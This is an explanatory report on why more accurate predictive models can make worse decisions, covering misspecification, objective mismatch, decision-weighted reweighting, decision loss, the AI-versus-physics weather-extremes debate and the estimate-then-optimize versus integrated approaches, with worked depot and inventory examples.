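# Why more accurate models can make worse decisions: misspecification, objective mismatch and reweighting

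## How the more accurate of two models can make the worse decisions

A predictive model is a function, fitted to data, that estimates something unknown from things that are known, such as next week's demand from this week's orders, the travel time on a road from the weather, or the next position of a robot arm from its present position and the command sent to its motors. People usually want these estimates to help them decide how much stock to order, which road to take or how to move the arm. Developers typically first train the model to predict as accurately as possible on average, and then a person or a program picks the action that would be best if the predictions were true.

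A model can become more accurate on average and still lead to worse decisions, although greater accuracy often helps. This problem has appeared in economic forecasting, operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources) and reinforcement learning (training a program to act by rewarding good results). In reinforcement learning, it is called *objective mismatch*, which means training a component on one objective and using it for another, with no guarantee that improving the first improves the second. The problem is greatest when the model cannot be right everywhere, because the training objective then determines where it will be wrong.

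### Six situations and two lines

As an example, a hypothetical depot faces six equally common situations, numbered x = 0 to x = 5, with workloads of 8, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 50 respectively. It needs an extra crew whenever the workload exceeds 10. Each wrong decision incurs a loss of 1, whether the manager sends for an unneeded crew or fails to send for a needed one. When deciding, the manager knows x but not the workload, and so relies on a model.

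Suppose the model has to be a straight line, a + bx. The *model class*, the set of functions that training can choose from, is then the set of all such lines. No straight line passes through all six workloads, so the class does not contain the true relationship, and the model is *misspecified*. Training also needs a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The most common loss is the squared difference between prediction and truth, and least squares finds the line with the lowest average squared difference. The *decision rule* turns a prediction into an action. In this example, the rule is to send for a crew if the predicted workload exceeds 10.

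Fitting a line by least squares gives 2.3 + 6.3x on all six situations and 8.8 + 1.4x on only the first five.

| Situation | Workload | Crew needed | Six-point line predicts | Five-point line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 8 | no | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| x = 1 | 11 | yes | 8.6 (wrong call) | 10.2 |
| x = 2 | 12 | yes | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| x = 3 | 13 | yes | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| x = 4 | 14 | yes | 27.4 | 14.4 |
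| x = 5 | 50 | yes | 33.7 | 15.8 |
| Mean squared error | | | 93 | 195 |
| Wrong calls | | | one in six | none |

The six-point line has less than half the squared error of the five-point line, but it leads to the only wrong decision in the table. At x = 1 it predicts 8.6, so the manager does not send for a crew, and the depot is one crew short.

*Regret* measures this as the expected cost of the decision taken minus that of the best available decision. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition. The best available decisions at the depot have zero cost, so regret there equals the share of wrong decisions, which is 1/6 for the six-point line and 0 for the five-point line.

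The six-point line in this example is more accurate by squared error. Mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the misses, reverses the order, at 8.1 for the six-point line and 6.1 for the five-point line. But choosing models by absolute error won't always lead to better decisions. It also averages over all situations without regard to the threshold of 10, and it favours the better line here because it gives less weight to one very large miss than squared error does.

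Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives a similar example, a choice between two routes. One route has a fixed cost of 1, and the other has a cost that varies with travel conditions, x. The correct point to switch routes is near x = 1, but the line that fits the cost data better puts it at x = 4. A line with a visibly worse fit puts the switch in the correct place.

### Where the accuracy went

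Moving from the five-point line to the six-point line cuts the squared error at x = 5 from about 1,170 to about 265, but raises the total over the other five situations from 1.6 to about 293. The overall squared error more than halves, so the six-point line is much better by least squares. It is worse for the depot, because the improvement at x = 5 doesn't change the decision there. The depot sends for the crew whether the prediction is 15.8 or 33.7. A line has only two parameters to adjust, and fitting all six points sets them mostly to reduce an error that doesn't affect any decision.

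Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) explain this behaviour in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* by showing that squared error combines penalties for every threshold a decision-maker might have. For a given threshold θ, the penalty is zero unless θ lies between the prediction and the truth. In that case the prediction is on the wrong side of θ, and the penalty is the distance from θ to the truth. The squared error is twice the sum of these penalties over all values of θ. At x = 5, the six-point line is penalised for thresholds from 33.7 to 50, and the five-point line for thresholds from 15.8 to 50. The depot's threshold of 10 lies in neither range, so the six-point line's smaller error at x = 5 makes no difference to the depot's decision.

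Another depot might have to make them. If the extra crew were needed only above a workload of 30, the six-point line would give the right decision every time, and the five-point line would give the wrong one at x = 5, where it matters. The six-point line scores better on squared error because it is the better line for a user whose threshold might be anywhere, but this manager has a single, known threshold.

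The same thing happens when people use least squares to sort items into classes. Christopher Bishop's textbook chapter *Linear Models for Classification* (2006) gives an example in which adding points far out on one side markedly shifts the boundary between two classes, even though the old boundary already classified those points correctly. At the depot, adding the sixth situation moves where the line crosses 10 from x = 0.86 to x = 1.23, past the situation at x = 1.

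### How far the weights must move

Least squares treats the six situations as equally important because they are equally common. Someone who cares about the calls can change this by attaching a weight to each situation and minimising the weighted average of the squared errors. For each set of weights, the *best fit under the weights* is the member of the model class that training approaches with unlimited data, given how much each region of inputs counts. In the table, the six-point line is the best fit under equal weights, and the five-point line is the best fit when x = 5 has a weight of zero.

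How small must the sixth weight be before the call at x = 1 comes right? Keep the other five weights at 1 and write w for the sixth. Solving the least-squares equations gives a prediction at x = 1 of

(510 + 390w) / (50 + 55w).

This exceeds 10 when 510 + 390w is greater than 500 + 550w, so w must be below 1/16. Halving the weight is not enough, because it only raises the prediction from 8.6 to 9.1. With a weight of 1/10 the prediction is 9.9, which still leads to a wrong decision. With a weight of 1/20 it is 10.04, and all six decisions are right.

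Reducing a situation's weight affects the fit in the same way as including it less often in the training data. If the sixth situation had appeared less than one-sixteenth as often as each of the others, ordinary least squares would have produced a line with no wrong calls. Whether the depot gets good decisions from an accuracy-trained model (one fitted to minimise average prediction error, without regard to its use) would then depend on how often the data happen to include a situation in which the decision is obvious.

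Shrinking the sixth weight also adds more error than necessary. The depot could instead leave it at 1 and raise the weight on x = 1. Once that weight passes about 5.8, the model leads to the right decision there. At a weight of 6, the best fit is roughly 4.15 + 5.87x, which predicts 10.02 at x = 1 and leads to no wrong decisions. Its mean squared error, with all six situations counted equally, is 94.3, only about one per cent above the minimum of 93.1, so the depot never needed to double the error. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would have shown almost no difference between this line and the most accurate one, or would have ranked the wrong one higher. The report later covers how to choose the weights and when weighting works at all.

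### When a better class removes the problem, and when no weights can

Reweighting moves errors around within a model class, but changing the class can remove them. Suppose the model gets one more input, a marker equal to 1 at x = 5 and 0 elsewhere, with its own parameter. With equal weights, least squares now fits the sixth situation exactly by setting that parameter to 34.2, and it fits the line 8.8 + 1.4x to the first five. Mean squared error drops to 0.27 and every decision is right. The larger class is still misspecified because the first five workloads do not lie on a line. At x = 1, for example, the model predicts 10.2 when the true value is 11. But no remaining error exceeds 0.8, and none puts a prediction on the wrong side of 10. Misspecification harms decisions only when the errors it causes change an action.

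If the model is still a plain line but the workloads are 12, 8, 8, 8, 8, 12, the depot needs a crew at the two ends and nowhere in between. No line gets every call right, whatever the weights. A line that exceeds 10 at x = 0 and at x = 5 also exceeds 10 everywhere between them, because each value in between is an average of the values at the ends. Bishop's chapter *Linear Models for Classification* proves the general result that, for any number of inputs, the region a linear rule assigns to one class is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight path between any two of its members.

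Weighting still makes some difference in this variant. With equal weights, the best fit is flat at 9.3, which gives the wrong call at both x = 0 and x = 5. Dropping x = 5 from the fit gives 10.4 − 0.8x, which gives the wrong call only at x = 5. No line can do better than one wrong call in six. To do better, the depot needs a different model class. Adding the marker for x = 5 is again enough, because the first five situations keep that line and the sixth gets its own value of 12.

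The regret of an accuracy-trained model therefore has two parts. Elmachtoub and colleagues define the first, δ, as the expected cost under the member of the class that fits best by likelihood, minus the expected cost under the member whose decisions cost least. Choosing a different member of the class can remove this part. In the original example, the accuracy-trained line has a regret of 1/6 and the best line has none, so δ is 1/6. With workloads high at both ends, the accuracy-trained line has a regret of 2/6 and the best line 1/6, so δ is again 1/6, but no choice of weights or training method can remove the other 1/6 while the model stays a line.

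### Why the conflict disappears when the class contains the truth

If we replace the line with a table of six entries, one for each situation, the model class contains the true relationship, and least squares finds it: 8, 11, 12, 13, 14, 50. Lowering the error at x = 5 no longer raises it at x = 1. Reweighting the situations doesn't change the result as long as no weight is zero, because the true table has the lowest possible error in each situation and therefore the lowest weighted average of those errors.

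The same argument applies more generally. In the setting that Elmachtoub and colleagues study, the model is a family of probability distributions, which is well specified if one member equals the true distribution and misspecified otherwise. Maximum likelihood picks the member that makes the observed data most probable. As data accumulate, this fit approaches the member closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. In a well-specified family, the closest member is the true distribution, so the decision that is best under the model is actually best, and regret goes to zero. If the family is misspecified, the closest member may not lead to the best decisions, because the divergence doesn't take into account the losses that decisions cause. Least squares is the special case of maximum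 likelihood in which the model has bell-shaped errors of constant spread.

An earlier paper, *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023), proves that with a well-specified model family and enough data, plain likelihood fitting beats choosing parameters by the quality of the resulting decisions. This holds across the entire distribution of regret, not just on average. When the model is misspecified, the decision-based approach does better.

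"Contains the truth" has to mean the truth that the decision depends on. Suppose the workload at x = 1 varied from day to day: 9 on two days out of three and 15 on the third. The average is 11, so a model that predicts averages perfectly would send for a crew every day. That is wrong on two days in three, while never sending for one is wrong on only one. The perfect model of the average therefore still produces a regret of 1/3, because the right decision depends on how often the workload exceeds 10. According to Liu, the average is enough when the cost of a decision is proportional to the unknown quantity, as with the length of a route, but generally not when the cost takes another form.

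Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives conditions under which the forecast with the lower squared error also does better under every other loss function for which the average is the best forecast. Both forecasters must use correctly specified models, both must have enough data to eliminate estimation error, and one must have all the information that the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can change with the loss function. Patton finds such changes in forecasts of US inflation. By squared error, the Federal Reserve staff beat a survey of professional forecasters, who in turn beat a survey of consumers, but the order changes under loss functions that penalize forecasts more heavily for being too high, or for being too low.

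In simulations from *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026), every method fits a linear model while the experimenters make the true cost function less and less linear. When the true function is linear, three methods trained to minimise the cost of the decisions made from their predictions perform about equally well. As the function becomes less linear, least squares deteriorates the most. One of the three decision-trained methods, RSPO+, makes the best decisions at every nonlinear setting, even though its prediction error is higher than that of the other two throughout. The data are synthetic and the experimenters chose the degree of misspecification, so the simulations show that the effect occurs but not how often to expect it in practice.

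### Where the name comes from

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch", as a survey of later work, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), confirms. The observation is older than the term. Ehm and colleagues credit Allan Murphy with noticing in 1977 that the ranking of two probability forecasts can depend on the scoring function, and Wei and colleagues found reinforcement learning papers that discussed the mismatch before it had that name.

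In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and action, and then uses that model to choose actions that earn reward. The training objective is the likelihood of the next state and doesn't include the reward. The section on planning describes experiments in which Lambert and colleagues measured how weakly a model's likelihood can be related to the reward the program earns.

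Lambert and colleagues trace the habit of training for likelihood to system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of machines and processes from measurements. Engineers first run the system through a planned set of movements to fit a model, then apply the model to whatever task comes up. According to Lambert and colleagues, this procedure assumes that the measurements cover every combination of state and action, that the supply of data is virtually infinite, and that the resulting model is adequate everywhere and will therefore serve any task.

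Model-based reinforcement learning makes all three assumptions hard to meet. Its purpose is to learn from few interactions, which rules out unlimited data. Its programs collect data while pursuing a goal, so most of the data come from the paths towards that goal, and much of the space goes unexplored. A model fitted to such data is accurate mainly near those paths. More data would not necessarily fix this. Wei and colleagues point out that in complex environments the error may stay above zero even with infinite data if the model is misspecified or too small. The depot is such a case. Its data cover all six situations and the workloads are known without error, so the first two assumptions hold. Only the third fails, and that is enough to produce the wrong decision at x = 1.

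## Finding which prediction errors change the decision

At the depot the harmful error is easy to find, because there are only six situations and every wrong call causes the same loss. When there are thousands of inputs and the losses are unequal, someone judging a model has to write down four things before looking at the errors: the available actions, the outcome that determines how well they turn out, the loss from each action under each outcome, and the decision rule. They can then calculate the regret from each prediction error.

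Action a has cost c(a, y) when the outcome is y. A decision-maker who receives the prediction ŷ picks the action that minimises c(a, ŷ) but incurs c(a, y).

### Actions that can be adjusted by degrees

Many decisions are about amounts, such as how much electricity to buy or how much to invest. Here a small prediction error leads to a slightly wrong action, and calculus gives the approximate cost. Let subscripts denote derivatives, so that c_aa measures how sharply the cost curves as the action changes, and c_ay measures how much a change in the outcome tilts that curve. At the best action the slope c_a is zero. If the outcome changes by a small amount e, the slope at the old action becomes c_ay × e, and the action has to move by −(c_ay / c_aa) × e to bring it back to zero. A prediction that is off by e shifts the action by this same amount. Near its lowest point the cost curve is roughly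 a parabola, so an action that is off by d costs about ½ × c_aa × d² more than the best one. Substituting the shift for d gives

regret ≈ ½ × (c_ay² / c_aa) × e².

The ratio c_ay² / c_aa is the *sensitivity* of the decision at that input.

For the cost c(a, y) = k a²/2 − a y, the formula is exact. Here a could be the amount invested in a project that returns y per unit, while k sets how fast the cost of investing rises. The best investment is y/k, the sensitivity is 1/k, and an error of e causes a regret of e²/(2k). Suppose k is 1 on half the inputs and 100 on the other half. An error of 1 causes a regret of 0.5 on the first half and 0.005 on the second. The regret is smaller when k = 100 because the error moves the investment only a hundredth as far, and regret depends on the square of that movement. This outweighs the effect of a larger k making each unit of misplaced investment more expensive.

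Two hypothetical models show the effect on a comparison:

| | Error where k = 1 | Error where k = 100 | Mean squared error | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.00 |

Model B has half the squared error of model A but nearly four times the regret. Multiplying each squared error by the sensitivity at its input, here 1 or 0.01, ranks the models correctly. These multipliers are *decision weights*, which are weights on examples that reflect how much a prediction error at that input worsens the decision. Only their ratios matter, and they can be used in both training and evaluation.

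For other costs, the formula holds only for small errors. With the cost e^a − a y, where e is now the base of natural logarithms, and a true outcome of 10, the sensitivity is 1/10. A prediction of 11 causes a regret of 0.047, close to the formula's 0.05. The regret is 3.07 for a prediction of 20, where the formula gives 5, and 1.93 for a prediction of 5, where the formula gives 1.25. Computing the two costs directly is safer for errors this large. The formula also fails when a limit fixes the action. If a budget cap holds the investment at the same level with or without the error, the error causes no regret.

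### Choices among separate options

When someone chooses among routes, suppliers or treatments, the action can't shift slightly. It stays the same until the prediction has moved far enough, and then it jumps. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed a loss for this kind of decision, which Liu restates. Let v be the list of true costs, v̂ the predicted list, and w*(v) the plan that is cheapest under costs v. The *decision loss* is

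v · w*(v̂) − v · w*(v),

the true cost of the plan chosen from the predictions minus the true cost of the best plan.

Suppose three routes take 10, 12 and 20 minutes. If a model predicts 5, 6 and 10 minutes, every prediction is half the true time, but the driver still takes the fastest route, so the decision loss is zero. If a model predicts 13, 12 and 20 minutes, only the first prediction is wrong, by 3 minutes, but the driver takes the second route, so the decision loss is 2 minutes.

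Liu's tutorial explains this geometrically for linear optimisation, in which the total cost is a weighted sum and the constraints are linear. The feasible plans form a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, and at least one corner is always optimal. The cost lists that share an optimal corner form a cone, a region that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. A prediction error, however large, causes decision loss only if it moves the prediction across a boundary into a different cone from the true costs.

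The sensitivity formula is no use here, because the decision loss is constant inside each cone and jumps at the edges. A more useful measure is the smallest change in the prediction that would change the decision, which Liu calls the distance to degeneracy. For a threshold rule such as the depot's, this is the distance from the prediction to 10.

Prediction errors cause large losses when they cross a boundary between options whose true costs differ substantially. An error near a boundary can change the decision and still do little harm. If two routes cost 11.9 and 12, a tiny error can swap their ranking, but the driver loses only 0.1. Liu shows that the decision loss is at most the size of the prediction error times the distance between the chosen plan and the best one.

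Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, make the same point about targeting. A firm might send an offer to every customer if the offer would raise that customer's chance of buying by at least one percentage point. The firm's decision doesn't change if it overestimates an effect that is truly above this threshold or underestimates one that is truly below it.

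### Where new data would help

If only some errors change decisions, some new measurements aren't worth collecting. In Liu's two-route example, the best route changes near x = 1, so Liu recommends collecting data for x between 0 and 2 rather than over the whole range from 0 to 8. Observations beyond x = 4 mostly improve the fit where the choice of route is already clear.

Liu also describes a stopping rule that keeps a margin of error around the prediction for each input and stops collecting data at that input once the margin is smaller than the distance to the nearest decision boundary. More data could still make the prediction more precise, but it would not change the action.

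Computing these distances can require solving the planning problem many times. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*. Multiplying all predicted costs by the same positive number does not change the decision, so they rescale each predicted cost vector to length one and collect data where the candidate models then disagree most. They prove that this method can stop earlier than one based on disagreement between the unscaled predictions if a clear gap in decision loss separates the best candidate models from the rest. In experiments on cardiovascular diagnosis and on assigning tasks to language models, it reached the same decision quality with substantially less data.

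The stopping rule can fail when the model is misspecified. With unlimited data, the depot's six-point line predicts 8.6 at x = 1 and has no sampling uncertainty. The boundary is 1.4 away, so a margin that covers only sampling error would end data collection there while the decision is still wrong. Comparing predictions with outcomes near the boundary would reveal the problem.

Extra data near a boundary also gives that region more weight in the fit of a misspecified model, which may help the decision. But Liu notes that adaptive data collection needs techniques such as reweighting to guarantee that the model converges. Weights that fully corrected for the uneven sampling would remove this benefit.

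### A forecast of the wrong quantity

Some decisions go wrong even with a perfect forecast of the average, as the depot's varying workload showed. The discussion so far doesn't cover them, because it assumes that the right prediction would lead to the right action. For example, suppose a shop pays 2.5 for each unit it orders and loses 10 for each sale it misses, and unsold stock is worthless. Demand is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, so the average is 30.

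Ordering 30 costs 75, plus an expected 60 in missed sales, for a total of 135. Ordering 40 costs 100, plus an expected 20 in missed sales, for a total of 120, which is the lowest possible. Ordering the perfectly predicted average therefore has a regret of 15. As Liu explains, the best order in this problem is a *quantile*, a level that demand stays below with a given probability. With a unit cost of 2.5 and a loss of 10 per missed sale, that probability is (10 − 2.5)/10, or 75 per cent.

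More data, a larger model class and decision weights don't remove this regret as long as the model is trained on squared error. Weighting doesn't help because every example at a given input gets the same weight, so the weighted squared error is still lowest at the average demand for that input. The shop has to forecast the quantile or the whole distribution of demand instead. With several products, a quantile for each may not be enough. Liu cites counterexamples in which no single-number forecast for each product leads to the best order.

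A model can also be trained to predict the wrong outcome. Fernández-Loría and Provost point out that the customers most likely to buy because of a promotion are not necessarily those on whom it earns the most profit. A useful test for either problem is to ask whether the decision rule would choose well if the model's forecast were exactly correct. If not, the target needs to change before anyone looks for the regions where the model is inaccurate.

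### Weather models and record-breaking extremes

Learned weather models are a real case of good average scores alongside poor results on important events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared them with a conventional model in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025). The published version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), compares the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the conventional high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

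The researchers counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed at a location went beyond anything observed there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Across all cases, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better at nearly all of them. But when only record-breaking cases were counted, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the new record exceeded the old one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

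Several later papers challenge this explanation. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested HRES and three learned models on the weather of 2022. The lead author of the original comparison is also an author of this paper. The table gives the results for heat records over all lead times from one to ten days, converted to counts per 100 observed records.

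| Model | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 |

HRES misses the fewest records but raises by far the most false alarms. An error score computed only on days when a record occurred leaves out false alarms, so it favours a model that predicts extremes too often. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that covers all days and penalises false alarms more than misses, HRES did considerably worse than the learned models at longer lead times.

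Which forecast is better for issuing warnings depends on how much more harm a missed record does than a false alarm. For every 100 records, HRES misses about 26 fewer than Aurora but raises about 88 more false alarms. If a warning goes out whenever the forecast exceeds the record, HRES is the better choice only when a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For deadly heat, it may well do more than that. A user of Aurora could also issue warnings at a lower forecast temperature, which would reduce misses but add false alarms.

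Zhang and colleagues knew of the forecaster's dilemma and ran checks that count false alarms. When they varied the warning threshold, HRES still separated records from other days better than GraphCast did. But they checked each model against a different estimate of the actual weather. Biegert and colleagues used a single reference for all the models and found that their forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, meaning forecasts that are systematically too high or too low for a given situation. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), found that after the same statistical recalibration of every model, the learned models were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

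Much of this miscalibration comes from training on squared error, which makes a model forecast the average over all the ways the weather might develop. That average is usually less extreme than the outcome on a record-breaking day. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even an ideal forecast of the average would show errors that grow with the margin of the record. If such a forecast is 38 degrees on many days and the actual temperatures are scattered around it, the forecast is at least 2 degrees too low on days that reach 40 and at least 5 degrees too low on days that reach 43. The growing error therefore doesn't show that a model can't extrapolate.

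A fairer test uses models that forecast a range of outcomes with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with extrapolation, since they learn from the same historical data. Later results for heat contradict this. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with the European Centre's ensemble, a set of physical simulations started from slightly different conditions. Three days ahead, the learned models scored 24 and 21 per cent better than the ensemble at predicting whether a heat record would occur. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the learned models' ensembles.

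Van Velthoven and colleagues found similar advantages for heat and mostly for cold, including well beyond the old records. However, only 28 heat cases met their most extreme threshold. Results for wind were mixed, and one of the four learned models did worse than the physical ensemble throughout. Some of the gains came from fewer false alarms rather than better forecasts of actual records. For example, the learned model WeatherNext 2 improved the overall score for heat records two days ahead by 20.8 per cent, but was 3.1 per cent worse on the records that occurred.

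The original gap therefore seems to come mainly from using a forecast of the average to answer a question about extremes, and from using a score that doesn't count false alarms. Records are rare and contribute little to an average over all days, which explains how the gap could stay hidden but not the direction of the errors. None of these studies isolates misspecification, and even a model class that contained the true relationship would produce forecasts too mild for record days if trained on squared error. Difficulty with extrapolation remains a possible cause for wind, where Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES still had smaller errors on observed records whichever reference data they used.

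### A procedure for checking a model

The check needs data the models have not seen and that resemble the conditions of use. For each case, the evaluator computes the action each candidate model would lead to and the loss that action would have caused given the actual outcome. When outcomes are noisy, nobody knows the loss of the best available decision exactly, but ranking the models doesn't require it. That loss is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' average losses equals the difference between their regrets.

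Sometimes the data show the result of only one action for each customer, who either received the offer or didn't. Fernández-Loría and Provost note that we can still use past assignments to estimate how well a model's choices would do on average. For example, if a coin flip decided who got the offer, we can estimate the result of following the model by averaging the results of customers whose treatment happened to match its recommendation.

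The next step is to divide the cases into regions and compare each region's share of the squared error with its share of the regret. For model A in the investment example, the inputs with k = 100 account for 90 per cent of the squared error but only 8 per cent of the regret, so improving the predictions there would barely reduce the regret. The regions should depend on the inputs or the forecasts, never on the outcomes, because grouping the days that turned out to be records, for example, brings back the forecaster's dilemma.

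When costs have jumps, a substitution test is more direct. You replace the predictions in one region with the actual values, or with the best available estimates if the outcomes are noisy, then recompute the decisions and see how much the total cost falls. At the depot, correcting the six-point line's prediction at x = 5 removes about 47 per cent of the line's squared error but none of its regret. Correcting the prediction at x = 1 removes all of the regret, though it accounts for only about 1 per cent of the squared error.

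The next step is to rank the candidate models by accuracy and by regret, and count how many pairs come out in the same order. The depot has three candidate lines: the six-point line, the five-point line and the line with extra weight on x = 1. The six-point line is the most accurate but the only one with any regret, so the two rankings disagree on both pairs that include it. The other two lines tie on regret. With real data, repeating the count on resampled cases shows how much of the disagreement is noise. It also helps to look separately at the few most accurate models, because accuracy and regret may agree well across a range that includes very poor models and still disagree among the models anyone would consider using.

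An average is probably misleading if most of a model's improvement comes from cases where every candidate model leads to the same action. A small average error can also mislead if the errors near a decision boundary mostly go in one direction. A ranking that changes with the score or the reference data needs explaining before anyone relies on it. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 weather comparison for forecasts two days ahead, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records against one estimate of the actual weather, and larger errors against another.

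If the costs are uncertain, an evaluator can compute the regret over a plausible range of costs and report where the ranking changes, as it does for HRES and Aurora at a cost ratio of 3.3. Users then only need to know whether their cost ratio is above or below that value.

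## Judging whether the model is misspecified enough to matter

Almost every model class is somewhat misspecified, because demand is never exactly normal and costs are never exactly linear. Detecting a departure from the truth with a statistical test is therefore not enough to decide whether to change the model. The departure matters if it harms decisions more than the extra noise introduced by the remedies would. The theory covers three ways of getting from data to a decision, and which is best depends on how wrong the model class is and how much data there is.

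### Three procedures

*Estimate-then-optimize* (ETO) fits a family of probability distributions by maximum likelihood, then picks the best decision under the fitted distribution. *Integrated estimation-optimization* (IEO) uses the same family but chooses the parameters that lead to the lowest-cost decisions on the training data. *Sample average approximation* (SAA) picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the data, without a distributional model.

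Let y₁, …, yₙ be the observed outcomes, c(a, y) the cost of action a under outcome y, and a(θ) the best action if the parameters are θ.

- ETO maximises the average of log p(yᵢ; θ) over θ, and takes the action a(θ).
- IEO minimises the average of c(a(θ), yᵢ) over θ, and takes the action a(θ).
- SAA minimises the average of c(a, yᵢ) over all actions a.

ETO produces an accuracy-trained model and IEO a decision-trained one. A later section covers the algorithms for IEO, which can be hard to compute.

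SAA is not always available. If the action should depend on inputs and no two past cases have the same inputs, SAA can give each past case the action that was best in hindsight, which doesn't help users choose an action for a new case. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* notes that users then have to restrict SAA to some class of rules, such as linear ones.

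### An inventory example

Suppose a warehouse faces a demand of 100 units on nine days out of ten and 200 units on the tenth. Each missing unit costs 19 and each spare unit costs 1. The best order is the 95 per cent quantile of demand, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. Demand is at or below 100 on only 90 per cent of days, so the warehouse should order 200, at an expected cost of 0.9 × 100 = 90.

An analyst who assumes normal demand and uses ETO will, given enough data, estimate a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 30. The analyst then orders the 95 per cent point of that distribution, which is 110 + 1.645 × 30, or about 159 units. This order leaves 59 spare units on ordinary days and a shortage of 41 on busy days, for an expected cost of about 131 and a regret of 41. More data makes the estimates of 110 and 30 more precise but doesn't change the order.

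Some normal distributions do lead to the right order. One has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 54.7. It describes demand less well, with an average log-likelihood 0.25 lower per day, but its 95 per cent point is 200. IEO can find this distribution or any other normal distribution with the same 95 per cent point. Because the normal family can produce any order, IEO and SAA always choose the same one.

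The expected regret depends on how many days of data the analyst has:

| Days of data | ETO | IEO and SAA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 | 35 |
| 30 | 44 | 18 |
| 50 | 42 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 41 | 0 |

IEO and SAA order 200 if more than 5 per cent of the observed days were busy. Otherwise they order 100, which has a regret of 100. After ten days there is a 35 per cent chance that no busy day has occurred.

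### What happens with unlimited data

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* proves the general version of the table's last row. When the family is misspecified, the regret of ETO approaches a level κ(ETO), that of IEO approaches κ(IEO), and that of SAA approaches zero, with

κ(ETO) ≥ κ(IEO) ≥ 0.

The difference κ(ETO) − κ(IEO) is δ from the depot example, the part of the regret that choosing a different member of the class would remove. In the warehouse, κ(ETO) is 41 and κ(IEO) is 0, so δ is 41. The inequalities allow ties, and κ(ETO) can be zero even when the family is misspecified.

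If the family is well specified, all three regrets go to zero. Estimation errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and the regret from a small error grows with the square of that error, so regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n for all three procedures. Multiplying the regret by n gives a quantity whose distribution converges as n grows, which allows the procedures to be compared. On this scale the order reverses. ETO's scaled regret is the least likely to exceed any given threshold and SAA's is the most likely, although ties are possible here too.

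This is because maximum likelihood is efficient. In a well-specified family, its variance reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance a well-behaved estimator can have, as data accumulate. IEO estimates the same parameters with at least as much variance. It still does at least as well as SAA because it is restricted to decisions that are best under some member of the family, which removes some of the noise when the family is right.

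If the warehouse's demand really were normal with standard deviation 30, the order chosen by ETO would have a variance of about

(1 + 1.645²/2) × 900/n ≈ 2,118/n.

The SAA order is the empirical 95 per cent quantile, whose variance is 0.95 × 0.05 divided by n times the squared density at that point, or about 4,019/n. The likelihood-based order has about 53 per cent of that variance. The empirical quantile depends only on how many days fall on each side of it, so demands of 60 and 140 count the same. ETO uses every value to estimate the mean and spread, then relies on the normal shape to calculate the 95 per cent quantile.

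The theorem applies only when there are no more parameters than decisions. This example has two parameters and one decision, the order quantity, so the comparison here comes directly from the variance formulas. If the analyst knew the standard deviation and estimated only the mean, the theorem would apply, and the variance of ETO would be 900/n, less than a quarter of the quantile's.

In this example, wrongly choosing ETO can cost far more than wrongly choosing SAA. With 50 days of truly normal demand, the large-sample formulas give an expected regret of about 1.5 for ETO and 2.8 for SAA, on top of an unavoidable cost of 62, so using SAA instead of ETO costs about 1.3 a day. With the two-valued demand, using ETO instead of SAA costs 31.

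### The newsvendor and portfolio experiments

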